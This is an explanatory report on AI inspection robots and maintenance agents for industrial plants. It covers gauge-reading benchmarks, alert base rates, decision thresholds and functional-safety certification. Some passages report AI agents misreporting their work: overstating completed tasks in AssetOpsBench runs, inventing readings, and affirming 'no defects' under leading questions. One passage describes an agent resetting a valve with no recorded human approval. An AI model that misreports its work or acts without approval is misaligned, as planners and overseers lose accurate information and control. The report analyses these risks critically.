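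On a dial, the value depends on the needle's angle. A gauge that covers 0 to 10 bar in a 270-degree sweep has 27 degrees per bar, so misjudging the needle by 5 degrees produces an error of about 0.2 bar. Misreading the printed scale can produce a much larger error. Some gauges have an inner scale in other units, and some have several needles for different decimal places, so a mistake can make the reading wrong by a factor of ten.

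In April 2026, Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, introduced a vision-language model from Google DeepMind that can read pressure gauges, level indicators and digital displays. They developed this ability with Boston Dynamics. It works best with what they call agentic vision, in which the model zooms in on the picture, marks points on it, and writes and runs code to calculate proportions. On their instrument-reading test, the success rates were:

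| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the predecessor | 23% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model | 67% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 86% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 with agentic vision | 93% |

The fairest comparison between the two robotics models excludes agentic vision, which the predecessor doesn't support. Without it, the predecessor scored 23% and the newer model 86%. Agentic vision, which lets the newer model zoom in and run code, added seven points to its score.

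Some press reports gave a higher figure. Messina (2026), in *I robot di Boston Dynamics possono interpretare manometri e termometri con precisione*, wrote that agentic vision raised accuracy from 23% to about 98%. Graesser and Xu give 93% for the same comparison, and 98% doesn't appear in their results for instrument reading. The most likely explanation is that someone misread or miscopied the number, though Messina doesn't name a source for it. The developer's figure of 93% is the one to use.

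Even 93% is hard to interpret, because Graesser and Xu's announcement doesn't state how many images they used, how many of those had glare, dirt or an awkward angle, or how close a reading had to be to count as a success. If the tolerance was half a tick mark, a failure might be a slightly inaccurate reading that no one would act on, but if it was loose, all of the failures would be serious. If the rate did carry over to a plant, a round of 100 gauges would produce about seven wrong readings.

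Ken Macken, who runs Workr Robotics, told Moore (2026), in *See Spot Reason*, that a robot reading a gauge in a quality-critical or safety-critical setting has to be correct every time. That standard is too strict to help much in choosing between methods, since people also misread gauges and the gauges themselves have a margin of error. But Macken is right that an average score can hide the errors that matter. Plant operators need to know how large the errors are and whether the software flags doubtful readings.

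Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* model card prohibits using the model for "safety-critical applications or work", which covers areas where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or property damage. Boston Dynamics, meanwhile, promotes inspections with the same model as a way to "prevent critical failures on your site". These positions can be compatible if the robot's readings only supplement the plant's existing safeguards, but they conflict if a plant removes a manual check or a fixed instrument because the robot now reads the gauge.

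In July 2026, Google released a successor. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report testing it on ten types of instrument, including rulers, linear scales and liquid thermometers. They write that it was the most accurate of the models they compared, but they give no percentage for instrument reading in the text of the announcement. They do give 91.3% for a different task, finding the moment in a video when an event happens. The model can also detect spills in video, but they present this as a way for a robot to notice that its own task has gone wrong, and they don't report a test on leaks in a plant.

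The robots that inspect plants may not use the newer model. Boston Dynamics names Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 as the model behind AIVI-Learning, and switched all enrolled customers to it on 8 April 2026. Hansen and Xu mention Spot only in a demonstration where it fetches a snack. Nothing in either announcement indicates that Orbit has moved to the newer model.

Boston Dynamics updates the models in the cloud, so they can change without customers installing anything. The company presents this as a benefit, since accuracy can improve without downtime. But a plant's own test results may come from a model it no longer uses. A new version could be better on average and still be worse at reading one unusual gauge, and the plant would find out only by repeating the test.

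### Recognising a bad view

Many wrong readings happen because a pipe hides part of the dial or the camera is too far to one side. Ho, Ginting and colleagues, from Stanford University and the robotics company Field AI, built software to recognise such bad views so that the robot can try again (*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, 2026).

Their software sorts views of a gauge into three classes. In a success, the gauge is centred and readable. In a known failure, the view is likely to give a wrong reading, for example because something blocks the needle or the angle is too wide. In an unfamiliar case, glare, shadow or blur prevents any reading.

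The method uses two world models, here neural networks that predict the next frame of a video. One was trained on 14 videos of successes and the other on 14 videos of known failures. Each should be fairly good at predicting the kind of video it was trained on and bad at predicting other kinds. The software compares each prediction with the actual next frame, using compressed versions of the images, and bases the video's score on its largest prediction error.

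It then needs a threshold above which an error counts as too large. Ho and colleagues set thresholds using conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives them from examples. They ran the success model on 45 more videos of successes and ranked the scores. A 90% threshold is the score that about 90% of these videos stay below. They did the same for the failure model with 37 more videos of failures.

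The software classes a new video as a success if it scores below the threshold for the success model only, and as a known failure if it scores below the threshold for the failure model only. If the video scores above both thresholds, the software treats it as unfamiliar.

Conformal prediction can come with a mathematical guarantee. If new successes come from the same conditions as the calibration videos, about 90% of them should fall below a 90% threshold, however the model works internally. But a dirty lens or a change in lighting breaks that assumption, and Ho and colleagues say they can't assume the guarantee holds in their setting. The guarantee also covers only how often good views pass, without limiting how many bad views pass too.

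The team compared seven ways of scoring the videos. The table shows the results for the one they considered most reliable, with the counts worked out from their percentages.

| Threshold | Successes recognised | Known failures recognised | Unfamiliar cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41 of 45 (91%) | 34 of 37 (92%) | 48 of 53 (91%) |
| 95% | 34 of 45 (76%) | 33 of 37 (89%) | 41 of 53 (77%) |
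| 100% | 4 of 45 (9%) | 0 of 37 | 0 of 53 |

The main result of over 90% accuracy therefore depends heavily on the threshold. Raising it makes each model accept more videos, and at 100% most videos probably fall below both thresholds and so get no class. Another scoring method appeared to do better, recognising 100% of unfamiliar cases at every threshold, but the team warns that it fits the calibration videos too closely.

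The sample is also small. The robots recognised 34 of 37 known failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 97%. The team appears to have picked the best score and threshold using the same test videos, which tends to make results look a little better than they would on new ones. The paper gives a total of 290 videos, but the subsets it lists add up to 257.

All the videos came from one office and one industrial site within one month, and a person steered the robot. An autonomous robot might approach gauges differently and record bad views of a kind the models have never processed.

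Ho and colleagues accept that their thresholds will let some failures through because, they write, avoiding false alarms matters more for safe deployment. They contradict this when they discuss the results, writing that false alarms are preferable to missed failures in safety-critical work. The second position is more convincing for this software. A false alarm about a good view usually just makes the robot look again, whereas a bad view that passes as good can put a wrong pressure reading into the plant's records with nothing to mark it as doubtful.

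The software classified videos about two to three and a half seconds before a human observer could tell how they would turn out. But when the team tried it on a Spot robot in an office, each classification took about three minutes, mainly because the images had to be sent to an outside computer. The robot zoomed in again after an unfamiliar view and put known failures on a list to revisit. The three-minute delay is acceptable for routine rounds, but the team says riskier tasks would need the models to run locally.

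A correct classification shows only that the view is good enough to attempt a reading, so the robot could still misread the gauge. The team also describes unfamiliar cases as "not unsafe", because the robot reports no incorrect measurement. But if glare hides a gauge on every round, the plant could miss a dangerous pressure for days, so an unreadable gauge should count as a missed inspection.

### The wording of the question

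A vision-language model's answer can also depend on the wording of the question. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a photograph of a damaged cable. When asked whether the object had any defects, a model correctly described frayed copper wires. But when asked to confirm that there were no major defects in the same photograph, it answered that there were none and described the insulation as intact.

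RobustMAD is a benchmark for small models, typically with up to 4 billion parameters, which a plant could run on its own equipment without sending pictures to the cloud. It has 410 photographs of objects such as bottles, cables and circuit boards, with 4,510 multiple-choice questions and 7,380 open-ended ones. Some questions are about things that aren't in the picture. The team also repeated the questions after adding motion blur to half of the photographs and darkening the other half. An AI model wrote the questions and answers, and 12 graduate-level experts spent about 560 hours checking them.

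The best small models did better than GPT-5 Nano, a larger commercial model, but Arunan and colleagues conclude that they still fall short of what safety-critical work requires. The models had trouble with fine details and poor images, and often left out information that an inspection report needs. They also tended to invent answers to questions that couldn't be answered from the picture.

The photographs show manufactured products instead of pumps on a patrol route, and the benchmark focuses on small models, so the results don't give an error rate for Spot's software. The errors are still relevant to inspection robots. If a van blocks the camera, the right answer to "Is there liquid under this pump?" is that the picture doesn't show the floor. If the model answers "no", the robot will miss any leak there, and the result will look the same as a clean inspection.

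An integrator can reduce this risk by using neutral questions and allowing "cannot tell" as an answer. A check like the one Ho and colleagues built could also reject the picture before the model receives it. To find out whether these measures work, the plant would need to test the whole chain on pictures of its own equipment, including some with real leaks and some where the view is blocked. It should repeat the test whenever someone rewrites a question, because new wording can change the error rate even if the robot, camera and model stay the same.

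## When should a system act on an uncertain finding?

Whether a plant should act on a robot's finding depends on how likely the finding is to be true, and on how the harm from acting on a false finding compares with the harm from ignoring a real fault. Findings are often much less likely to be true than the robot's error rates suggest, because most of the equipment it checks on any given day is fine.

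### How a good detector produces mostly false alarms

The numbers in this example are invented. Robots check 1,000 points a day, and one of them is faulty. The software detects 95% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of sound items. On an average day, the plant gets 0.95 alerts about the real fault and 999 × 0.02 ≈ 20 false ones. That makes about 21 alerts, and the chance that any one of them is real is

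0.95 / (0.95 + 19.98) ≈ 4.5%

A supplier could truthfully advertise that the software detects 95% of faults, even though more than 95% of the alerts the maintenance planner receives are false.

The share of the alerts that are real depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of points that are faulty. If one point in 100 were faulty, about 32% of the alerts would be real. If one in 10,000 were faulty, fewer than 0.5% would be.

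A second sensor can help a lot. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, which compare the chance that an item is faulty with the chance that it is sound. Before any reading, the odds are 1 to 999. An alert is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5 times as likely from a faulty item as from a sound one, so it raises the odds to 47.5 to 999, which is the same 4.5% probability. If a second sensor with the same error rates also flags the item, the odds rise by another factor of 47.5 to about 2.26 to 1, or a 69% chance that the finding is true.

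However, a plant that acts only when both sensors agree misses more faults. It catches 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of them, so the share it misses rises from 5% to 9.75%.

The calculation also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. But fog can mislead two cameras at once, and the same AI model can misread both cameras' photographs in the same way. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms instead of 2%, about ten false alarms a day survive the second check, and a finding that both sensors support is only 8.3% likely to be true. If the second sensor repeats every finding from the first, the likelihood stays at 4.5%.

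Accurate sensor readings can suggest a fault where there is none. Suppose a vibration sensor on a substation transformer gives an unusually high reading, and a second sensor confirms it. Both are accurate, but the cause is a road crew compacting asphalt outside the fence. An engineer who drove past the crew that morning would attribute the readings to the roadwork. A decision system that receives only vibration data would not have that information, and more sensors on the same transformer wouldn't provide it.

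Readings from the neighbouring transformers would help distinguish roadworks from a loose part, because roadworks shake those transformers too and a loose part inside one transformer mostly doesn't. A list of planned roadworks would also help. A plant that measures its false-alarm rate on a test bench will miss false alarms caused by things like roadworks and so underestimate the rate.

### Comparing the two mistakes

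A finding that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Let p be the probability that the finding is true, C the cost of acting when nothing is wrong, and L the loss that acting prevents when the fault is real, minus the cost of the response.

If the system acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − p) × C. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × L. Acting is cheaper when

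(1 − p) × C < p × L

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

If an unnecessary work order costs $500 and a necessary one prevents a $50,000 loss, the threshold is 500 / 50,500, or about 1%. For a shutdown that costs $2 million and could prevent a $20 million loss, the threshold is 2 / 22, or about 9.1%. These costs are also invented. The table applies both thresholds to the earlier example.

| Evidence | Chance the fault is real | $500 work order? | $2 million shutdown? |
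|---|---|---|---|
| No reading yet | 0.1% | No | No |
| One sensor flags the item | 4.5% | Yes | No |
| Two independent sensors flag it | 69% | Yes | Yes |
| Two flag it, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 8.3% | Yes | No |
| One flags it, an independent second one doesn't | 0.24% | No | No |

Treating the two sensors as independent when they share errors would lead this plant to shut down at 8.3%, below its own threshold.

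The last row also shows why a second measurement can be worthwhile even when one alert justifies a work order. With one sensor, the plant loses about $10,000 a day on unnecessary orders and an average of $2,500 on missed faults. If it requires both sensors to agree, it loses about $200 on unnecessary orders and $4,900 on missed faults. That saves roughly $7,400 a day, minus the cost of rechecking 21 points.

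However, requiring both sensors to agree before an inspection isn't always the better policy. If a missed fault cost more than about $206,000, a $500 inspection would be worthwhile even after the second sensor found nothing.

The p in the rule is easy to confuse with the confidence score that many AI models attach to an answer. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance only if about 90% of past findings with that score turned out to be true. The plant can check this by recording what crews find when they arrive. Until then, it has no good reason to use the score as p.

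### What the formula leaves out

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but a robot can often go back and look again. Suppose the finding is 69% likely to be true and the response is the $2 million shutdown. Acting at once has an expected cost of about $0.6 million, from the 31% chance that the shutdown is unnecessary. If a second look would settle the question, waiting has an expected cost of 0.69 × $20 million × f, where f is the chance that a real fault causes the accident before the robot returns. Waiting is cheaper only if f is below about 4.4%. Over ten minutes, f may be that low for a slowly dripping seal, but probably not for a spray of hot hydrocarbon.

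The formula can include harm to people only if someone puts a price on injury and death. A company that does this may still leave out losses that fall on others. If half of the $20 million would fall on neighbours and the company counts only its own half, its threshold for the shutdown rises from 9.1% to 16.7%. It would then keep the plant running at probabilities between those two figures, even though the full loss justifies stopping.

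The response can also be dangerous. A technician who goes to inspect a suspected gas leak is in most danger when the finding is true. Stopping a pump can overheat whatever the pump was cooling, and closing a valve can raise the pressure upstream. Shutdowns and restarts are also risky, because temperatures and pressures change quickly and operators perform steps they rarely practise. An engineer can subtract these harms from L when the fault is real and add them to C when it isn't. If the response would do more harm than the fault, no value of p justifies it, and the plant needs a different response.

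C also grows with the number of alerts. One unnecessary inspection takes a technician's time. Twenty a day also add to the workload of whoever reviews the findings, and may delay the repair of something that is broken.

### Limits learned from past readings

The false-alarm rate depends partly on where the plant sets its limits. Boston Dynamics says Orbit's automatic temperature limits include a minimum as well as a maximum. An unusually cold reading can mean a failed heater or a blocked pipe. The company's description omits the formula, the number of samples and whether the limits keep updating.

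A common way to set such limits is to allow three standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings scatter, on either side of the average past reading. If healthy readings follow a bell curve, about 2.7 in 1,000 fall outside these limits by chance, so a plant that checks 1,000 points once a day would get about three false alarms a day. The false-alarm rate is the same for a cheap fan and a critical compressor, although the cost rule would usually set a lower bar for acting on the compressor.

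These limits can miss a slow failure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bearing averages 60 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, so its upper limit is 66 °C. It then starts to wear out, warming by 0.1 °C a day. If the limit is fixed, the bearing's average temperature passes it after 60 days. But if the software recalculates the limit each day from the last 30 daily readings, the limit rises with the bearing's temperature. After a year, the bearing is at about 96 °C and the limit is at about 101 °C. An occasional high reading may cross the limit, but the average temperature stays below it.

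A faster rise wouldn't necessarily trigger an alert. If the temperature climbs by r degrees a day, today's reading is 15.5r above the average of the last 30. But the climb also spreads those 30 readings out, so three standard deviations are at least 26r. Once all 30 readings come from the period of steady warming, today's reading stays within the limit however large r is. A sudden jump from a stable temperature would still trigger an alert.

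Comparing each reading with a stored record of the healthy machine avoids this problem. Canh, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGuard ASF*, describe a system for humanoid robots that does so. By default, it gives a warning when a spot is more than 15 °C above its reference image, which would catch the bearing after 150 days. It also estimates the time left before a fixed limit:

time left = (limit − current temperature) / rate of warming

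A bearing at 80 °C that warms by 0.1 °C a day would reach its 90 °C limit in 100 days, which leaves enough time for an ordinary repair.

A stored reference has to come from a healthy machine. If a bearing was already failing when the robot first recorded it, the reference includes the fault. Hot weather and heavier loads can also push a healthy machine past a limit that engineers set in winter. A plant can reduce both problems by keeping the manufacturer's maximum temperature as a second limit and by requiring an engineer's approval before the software replaces a reference.

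### How well do AI agents choose a response?

Tests of AI agents usually count completed tasks and weight every failure equally. A plant deciding what to delegate also needs to know which failures have the worst consequences.

#### Robots that respond to hazards

SafeGuard ASF, from the company Strike Robotics, covers fires, overheated pipes and intruders. Its agent repeatedly generates a short analysis of the situation, calls one of 23 software tools and uses the result in the next step. Six of the tools carry out actions, such as operating a valve remotely or releasing fire suppressant.

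Canh and colleagues report that their system detected the hazard and responded appropriately in 89.3% of trials in a simulated factory, compared with 76% for a system that used only fixed thresholds. They write that they ran 20 trials per hazard, but their success rates of 92%, 88% and 88% are impossible with 20 trials, because each trial changes the rate by five percentage points. The rates would fit 50 trials per hazard. If each system had only 60 trials in total, chance alone could just about explain the difference between them.

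One simulated case goes further than anything companies describe in real plants. The robot found a pipe at 125.8 °C instead of its normal 65 °C. The system measured along the pipe, found the hottest point at a control valve and diagnosed the valve as stuck at 15% open instead of 65%. The valve was reset remotely two minutes after the first detection, and the temperature returned to normal within five minutes. The paper doesn't mention anyone approving the reset.

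The diagnosis was right in this simulation, but a single case doesn't show how often the agent would reset a valve that was working properly. In a real plant, the control system may already detect when a valve is in the wrong position, and checking that signal first would provide a second source of evidence with little extra effort. Plant operators could also withhold the valve tool from the agent, which is a more dependable limit than an instruction not to use it.

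The agent needed about a second to reason, whereas fixed rules took less than 50 milliseconds. The team therefore lets immediate safety actions start without waiting for the agent to finish reasoning. They tested a physical robot on walking, avoiding obstacles, recognising people and shaking hands, but not on responding to an industrial hazard.

In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues (2025) tested a small wheeled robot in a university workshop and hallway. One AI model wrote a caption for each camera image, and a language model used the caption to classify the scene as hazardous, a conflict or clear. Simpler software chose the response by matching keywords to a fixed list of actions, such as a siren and a notification for a firearm, or a report and a detour for a spill.

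Of 125 reported trials, 114 (91.2%) gave the correct result. The hazards were large printed pictures that filled most of the robot's view, so they were much easier to detect than a thin film of oil behind a pump. In a separate evaluation of 196 images, accuracy was 82.1%, with 15 missed hazards and 20 false alarms.

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how common hazards are. About half of those 196 images contained a hazard, so 80% of the alerts were real. If a plant inspected 1,000 points a day and one had a fault, the same error rates would produce about 203 alerts a day, and only 0.4% would be real. That is too low to justify even the $500 inspection.

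In a survey of 30 people, 73% agreed that the detection feature made them feel safer. The 91.2% accuracy comes from the 125 trials, although the paper's abstract presents it as a result of this user study. The survey measured how people felt about the robot, and people can feel safer around a robot even if it often chooses the wrong response.

#### Agents that handle maintenance

The most detailed tests of maintenance decisions use *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from IBM, which sells maintenance software. Its 141 tasks, written with reliability engineers over 18 months, use sensor readings, failure records and work orders for four chillers and two air-handling units in a data centre. The benchmark includes no robots, but the agents it tests face the same kind of decision that would follow a robot's finding.

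In one task, the user asks for a forecast of a chiller's energy use, but the recorded power is zero all week because the chiller was off. The right answer is that there isn't enough data, and an agent that produces a plausible forecast anyway has failed the task.

GPT-4.1, the best of the seven language models in the main comparison, completed 65% of the tasks when a supervising agent chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one, but only 38% when the agent had to plan all the steps in advance. Two smaller models did well on sensor and diagnosis tasks but completed only 2 and 7 of the 36 work-order tasks, which is a poor sign for plants that want to run a small model on site and let it write the orders.

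Some of the failures would be hard for a plant to notice. Among 881 recorded runs, Patel and colleagues counted 122 cases in which the agent overstated what it had completed. If an agent reports that it has ordered an inspection of the leaking pump but no order exists, the planner may stop worrying about the leak. The team also found that letting agents ask for clarification raised one model's completion rate from 59% to 66%.

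A language model did the grading, so the scores also include some grading error. The team chose this model from several candidates because it agreed best with four human experts on 40 tasks.

A competition produced more recent results on the same benchmark. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* that 149 teams registered and 11 qualified for the final ranking. The winner scored 57.0 out of 100. All the teams had to use the same older model, Llama 3 70B, so the competition measured how well they built software around it.

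Public scores did not predict performance on hidden tasks about unfamiliar equipment. In the part of the competition that tested plan execution, the team that led on the public tasks fell from 8 of 11 there to 5 of 11 on the hidden tasks, while two other teams rose from 5 to 7. The correlation between public and hidden scores across 13 teams was −0.13. With so few teams and tasks, a modest real correlation could have gone undetected, but a plant still shouldn't choose an agent by its public score. The strongest entries in this part gained from better fallbacks and cleaning up the model's answers, without any new agent design.

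Better access to data may matter as much as a better model. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, found that many failures on the benchmark were made-up equipment numbers, miscounted events and invented readings. When they put the records into a database that stores the links between machines, sensors and faults, and had GPT-4 write queries for it, the success rate rose from 65% to 82–83%. Both researchers work for the company that makes the database, so an independent replication would be useful.

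Fixed, hand-written programs with no language model solved 137 of 139 tasks. The comparison favors the programs because they were written for these particular kinds of task, but plant operators also know many of their questions in advance. For a finding such as "liquid under a hydrocarbon pump", a fixed rule may be more reliable than an agent, and an engineer can read the rule before anyone switches it on.

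Newer models do better on a related set of 99 tasks about predicting equipment failures. In *PHMForge* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 has a success rate of 80.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 64.6%. The paper cites about 85% as the accuracy that industrial studies usually require before an agent works unsupervised. A single threshold can't suit every action, though. If 15 of 100 work orders are unnecessary, the plant in the earlier example wastes $7,500, but 15 unnecessary shutdowns would cost it $30 million.

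Scores also vary widely by type of equipment. In further tests by the original IBM team, agents completed 26.7% of 15 tasks about compressor faults on metro trains, but nearly all of 42 tasks from a maintenance system already in use. *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026) extends the benchmark to transformers, which would make it more relevant to substations. Outside industrial plants, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* tests agents on finding the cause of failures in live computer systems. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%.

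Zhou, Patel and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Deployed AI Agents for Industrial Asset Management*, describe agents that analyse equipment events and help automate work orders. Site engineers reported diagnosing problems 25% to 40% faster and having fewer unplanned stoppages. The team also concluded that the agents need safeguards against invented information while they run. Faster diagnosis is a benefit, but it doesn't show how many of the work orders were necessary, and a plant would need to know that before letting the agents issue them alone.

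## Which actions may a machine take alone under process-safety practice?

For decades, safety instrumented systems have shut down industrial plants without human approval, because pressure can rise to dangerous levels faster than a control-room operator can respond. Process-safety practice therefore has no general rule that a person must approve a shutdown. It does require evidence that the system will work when needed, and no supplier has published such evidence for a robot's findings.

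A robot's finding can trigger a record, an alert or an inspection on its own, provided the plant would still be safe if the robot missed every fault. A shutdown that relies on the robot would have to meet the same standards as any other safety system.

### Why plants trust automatic shutdowns

When the reading from a fixed gas detector beside a leaking pump reaches its limit, the safety instrumented system cuts power to the motor and the shut-off valves, and springs push the valves closed. Engineers call this a trip. Long before the leak, they made the difficult judgement of what gas concentration should stop the pump, so during the leak the system only compares the detector's reading with that limit.

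*Functional safety*, from Britain's workplace-safety regulator HSE, contrasts trip systems with control systems, which companies normally design for flexible operation and high production rather than to prevent accidents. A control-system failure can start an accident, so HSE expects the trip system to be sufficiently independent of the control system. HSE also recommends fail-safe designs, such as a valve that closes when it loses power or its signal.

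A safety system can be broken for months without anyone noticing, because it normally has nothing to do. Technicians look for hidden faults with proof tests, in which they check that the sensor, logic and valves still work. Engineers express the remaining risk as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when a real emergency calls on it. For a simple system, the average is roughly

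λT / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous hidden failures and T is the time between tests. If the pump's trip fails this way once in 50 years on average and technicians test it every year, the result is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, or one failure in 100 demands.

That figure assumes that the test reveals every hidden fault. The regulator HSE warns in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* that tests sometimes miss faults, for instance because technicians can't test a part while the process is running. If the yearly test reveals only 90% of the faults and the rest stay hidden until the company replaces the system after ten years, the average nearly doubles, to 0.019.

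Two international standards set out how to design and maintain such systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industries. Both cover the whole life of a system, from the first hazard analysis through modification to removal. HSE treats the British editions as its benchmark of good practice, though this does not settle their legal force.

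IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a system that has to act no more than once a year, they are:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A trip that fails once in 100 demands is at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. A low enough probability of failure doesn't earn a level by itself, because safety integrity also covers systematic failures such as software errors, according to the IEC (2022), which publishes both standards. A software error gives the same wrong answer every time the same conditions occur, rather than arising at a rate λ as wear does, so the standards also require particular methods for designing, reviewing and testing software.

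The level applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve, so better detection does not make up for a valve that sticks. HSE notes that valves, motor switches and other parts that carry out the action are often the least reliable.

### Does a patrolling robot count as a safeguard?

Layer-of-protection analysis is a standard way to check whether a plant has enough safeguards. An engineer estimates how often an accident would happen without them, then lowers that estimate for each protection layer, meaning each independent safeguard that could stop the accident.

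Suppose the pump's seal leaks badly once in ten years, and one such leak in ten catches fire if nobody stops it:

0.1 leaks a year × 0.1 = 0.01 fires a year

The trip fails once in 100 demands, which leaves

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 fires a year

The company's target for this kind of fire is one in 100,000 years, so it needs another layer of protection that stops nine out of ten of the remaining fires.

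The robot might look like a candidate. But suppose that someone has to find the leak within 30 minutes to prevent the fire. The robot passes every eight hours, and the leak is equally likely to start at any time. The chance that a visit falls within those 30 minutes is

0.5 / 8 = 6.25%

Even a robot that never missed a leak would therefore be in time for only 6.25% of leaks, far short of the 90% needed. Expected fires would fall from 0.0001 to about 0.000094 a year.

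More frequent rounds would help, but even a perfect robot would have to pass every 33 minutes. If stopping the pump and closing the valves takes ten of the 30 minutes, the interval shrinks to about 22 minutes, or 65 visits a day to one pump. At 180 inspections a day, the rate Equinor's engineer reports for Roberta, one robot could cover two such pumps. Real robots also miss some leaks and spend time charging. A robot that is available 95% of the time and detects 95% of leaks when available catches only 90.25% of leaks overall, even if its timing is always right.

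Relying on a human response uses up more of the allowance for failure. HSE says an operator typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten, which careful design and training may reduce to one in 100 at best. If the robot alerts an operator who then has to stop the pump, the typical operator failure rate alone uses up the one failure in ten that a tenfold credit permits, so the robot could never fail or be late.

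The layer also has to be independent of the trip. If the trip failed because a shut-off valve stuck, an operator who responds to the robot's alert by trying to close the same valve will fail too.

Claiming a larger benefit would bring stricter rules. Wood, an engineer at a British chemical plant, writes in *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* that good practice for any instrumented system credited with more than a tenfold risk reduction is to follow IEC 61508 and standards based on it, such as IEC 61511. Most inspection robots fall below this threshold, but Wood adds that such systems can still contribute to safe operation.

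The company could better close the gap for this pump by making the trip more reliable, or by fitting a second seal with an alarm that sounds when the first one fails. Fixed instruments measure continuously, so they don't have the patrol's timing problem.

### Faults that give days of warning

Patrols are much more useful when a fault develops slowly. If a seal drips for two days before it fails, a robot that patrols every eight hours passes it six times. Even if the robot detects the drip on only half of its visits, it has about a 1.6% chance (0.5⁶) of missing it all six times.

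This assumes that each visit is an independent chance to detect the drip. If a pipe hides the drip from the waypoint, the robot will miss it on all six visits. Varying the camera position between rounds would make the visits more independent, and would probably help more than adding visits from the same spot.

Finding slow faults prevents some bad leaks, rather than stopping fires after a leak has begun. Suppose half of the bad leaks start as drips, and the robot finds 90% of those early enough for a crew to replace the seal. Bad leaks fall from 0.1 to 0.055 a year, and fires from 0.0001 to 0.000055. This nearly halves the risk, whereas the same robot looking for sudden leaks reduces it by about 6% at best. The risk is still above the target, because the robot can't prevent the half of bad leaks that come without warning.

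A company can easily count this benefit twice. Estimates of leak frequency usually come from plants where people walked inspection rounds and caught some drips. If the robot replaces those rounds, the estimate of 0.1 leaks a year may already include the benefit of early detection. The risk could rise if the robot detects fewer drips than the operators did.

Robots could also help maintain the safety systems. HSE lists the control of isolation valves as a way to reduce dangerous sensor failures, because a closed valve can cut a pressure sensor off from the process it measures. If a robot photographed these valves on every round, the images could reveal one that a technician left closed after a test. If the robot missed it, the plant would be no worse off, as long as technicians kept doing their own checks.

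### Why learned perception is hard to certify

A company might still want to use the robot's camera as a sensor in a trip, perhaps by stationing the robot permanently beside the pump. It would need to show that an AI model can recognise a leak reliably enough.

The main international document on this is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts AI technology into three classes:

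- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards cover only part of what is needed, but additional methods can make up the difference.
- **Class III:** no known methods can reduce the risk sufficiently.

Deep-learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III. TR 5469 does not assign vision-language models to a class, but Class III is more likely for one used to trigger a trip, because these models are large and can give a wide range of answers.

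The document also grades uses of AI by their effect on safety. The strictest level covers AI that can make automated decisions within a safety system, such as a camera that trips the pump. The mildest covers AI that cannot affect a safety function because engineers have separated the two. A level in between covers AI that is outside the safety system but affects how often that system has to act. A robot that finds dripping seals probably belongs there, since it reduces the number of leaks that become serious enough to trip the pump. A company therefore can't assume that a robot that only creates work orders has no effect on safety.

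Learned models are hard to verify. An engineer can specify a gas trip in one sentence, such as "stop the pump when the gas reaches this concentration", but nobody can write a rule that describes every puddle, so the training photographs take the place of the specification. As a result, a reviewer can't trace a particular behaviour to a particular requirement, and the model may not learn to recognise a fault that is missing from the photographs.

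Retraining a model to fix one weakness can also create another. In conventional software, engineers usually keep the safeguards against different hazards separate so that they can test each one. In a trained model, adding more pictures of wet concrete may change how it classifies oil on steel, so the developer has to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones.

Conditions also change after the tests. New lighting or a replacement camera can produce pictures unlike those in the training data, and TR 5469 attributes the resulting loss of performance to data drift. A fixed gas detector can drift too, but a technician can check it against a gas of known concentration. There is no comparably simple check for a model that has to recognise leaks in general.

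Testing can still provide useful evidence. If a detector finds every one of n staged leaks, the plant can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below p when

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that an AI model misses fewer than 10% of leaks requires 29 staged leaks without a miss. Showing a miss rate below 1% requires 299, and below 0.1% requires 2,995. A single plant could stage 29 leaks, so the statistics alone don't rule out a modest safety credit for AI. But the staged leaks have to represent real ones in size, position, weather and lighting, and the result applies only to the model tested.

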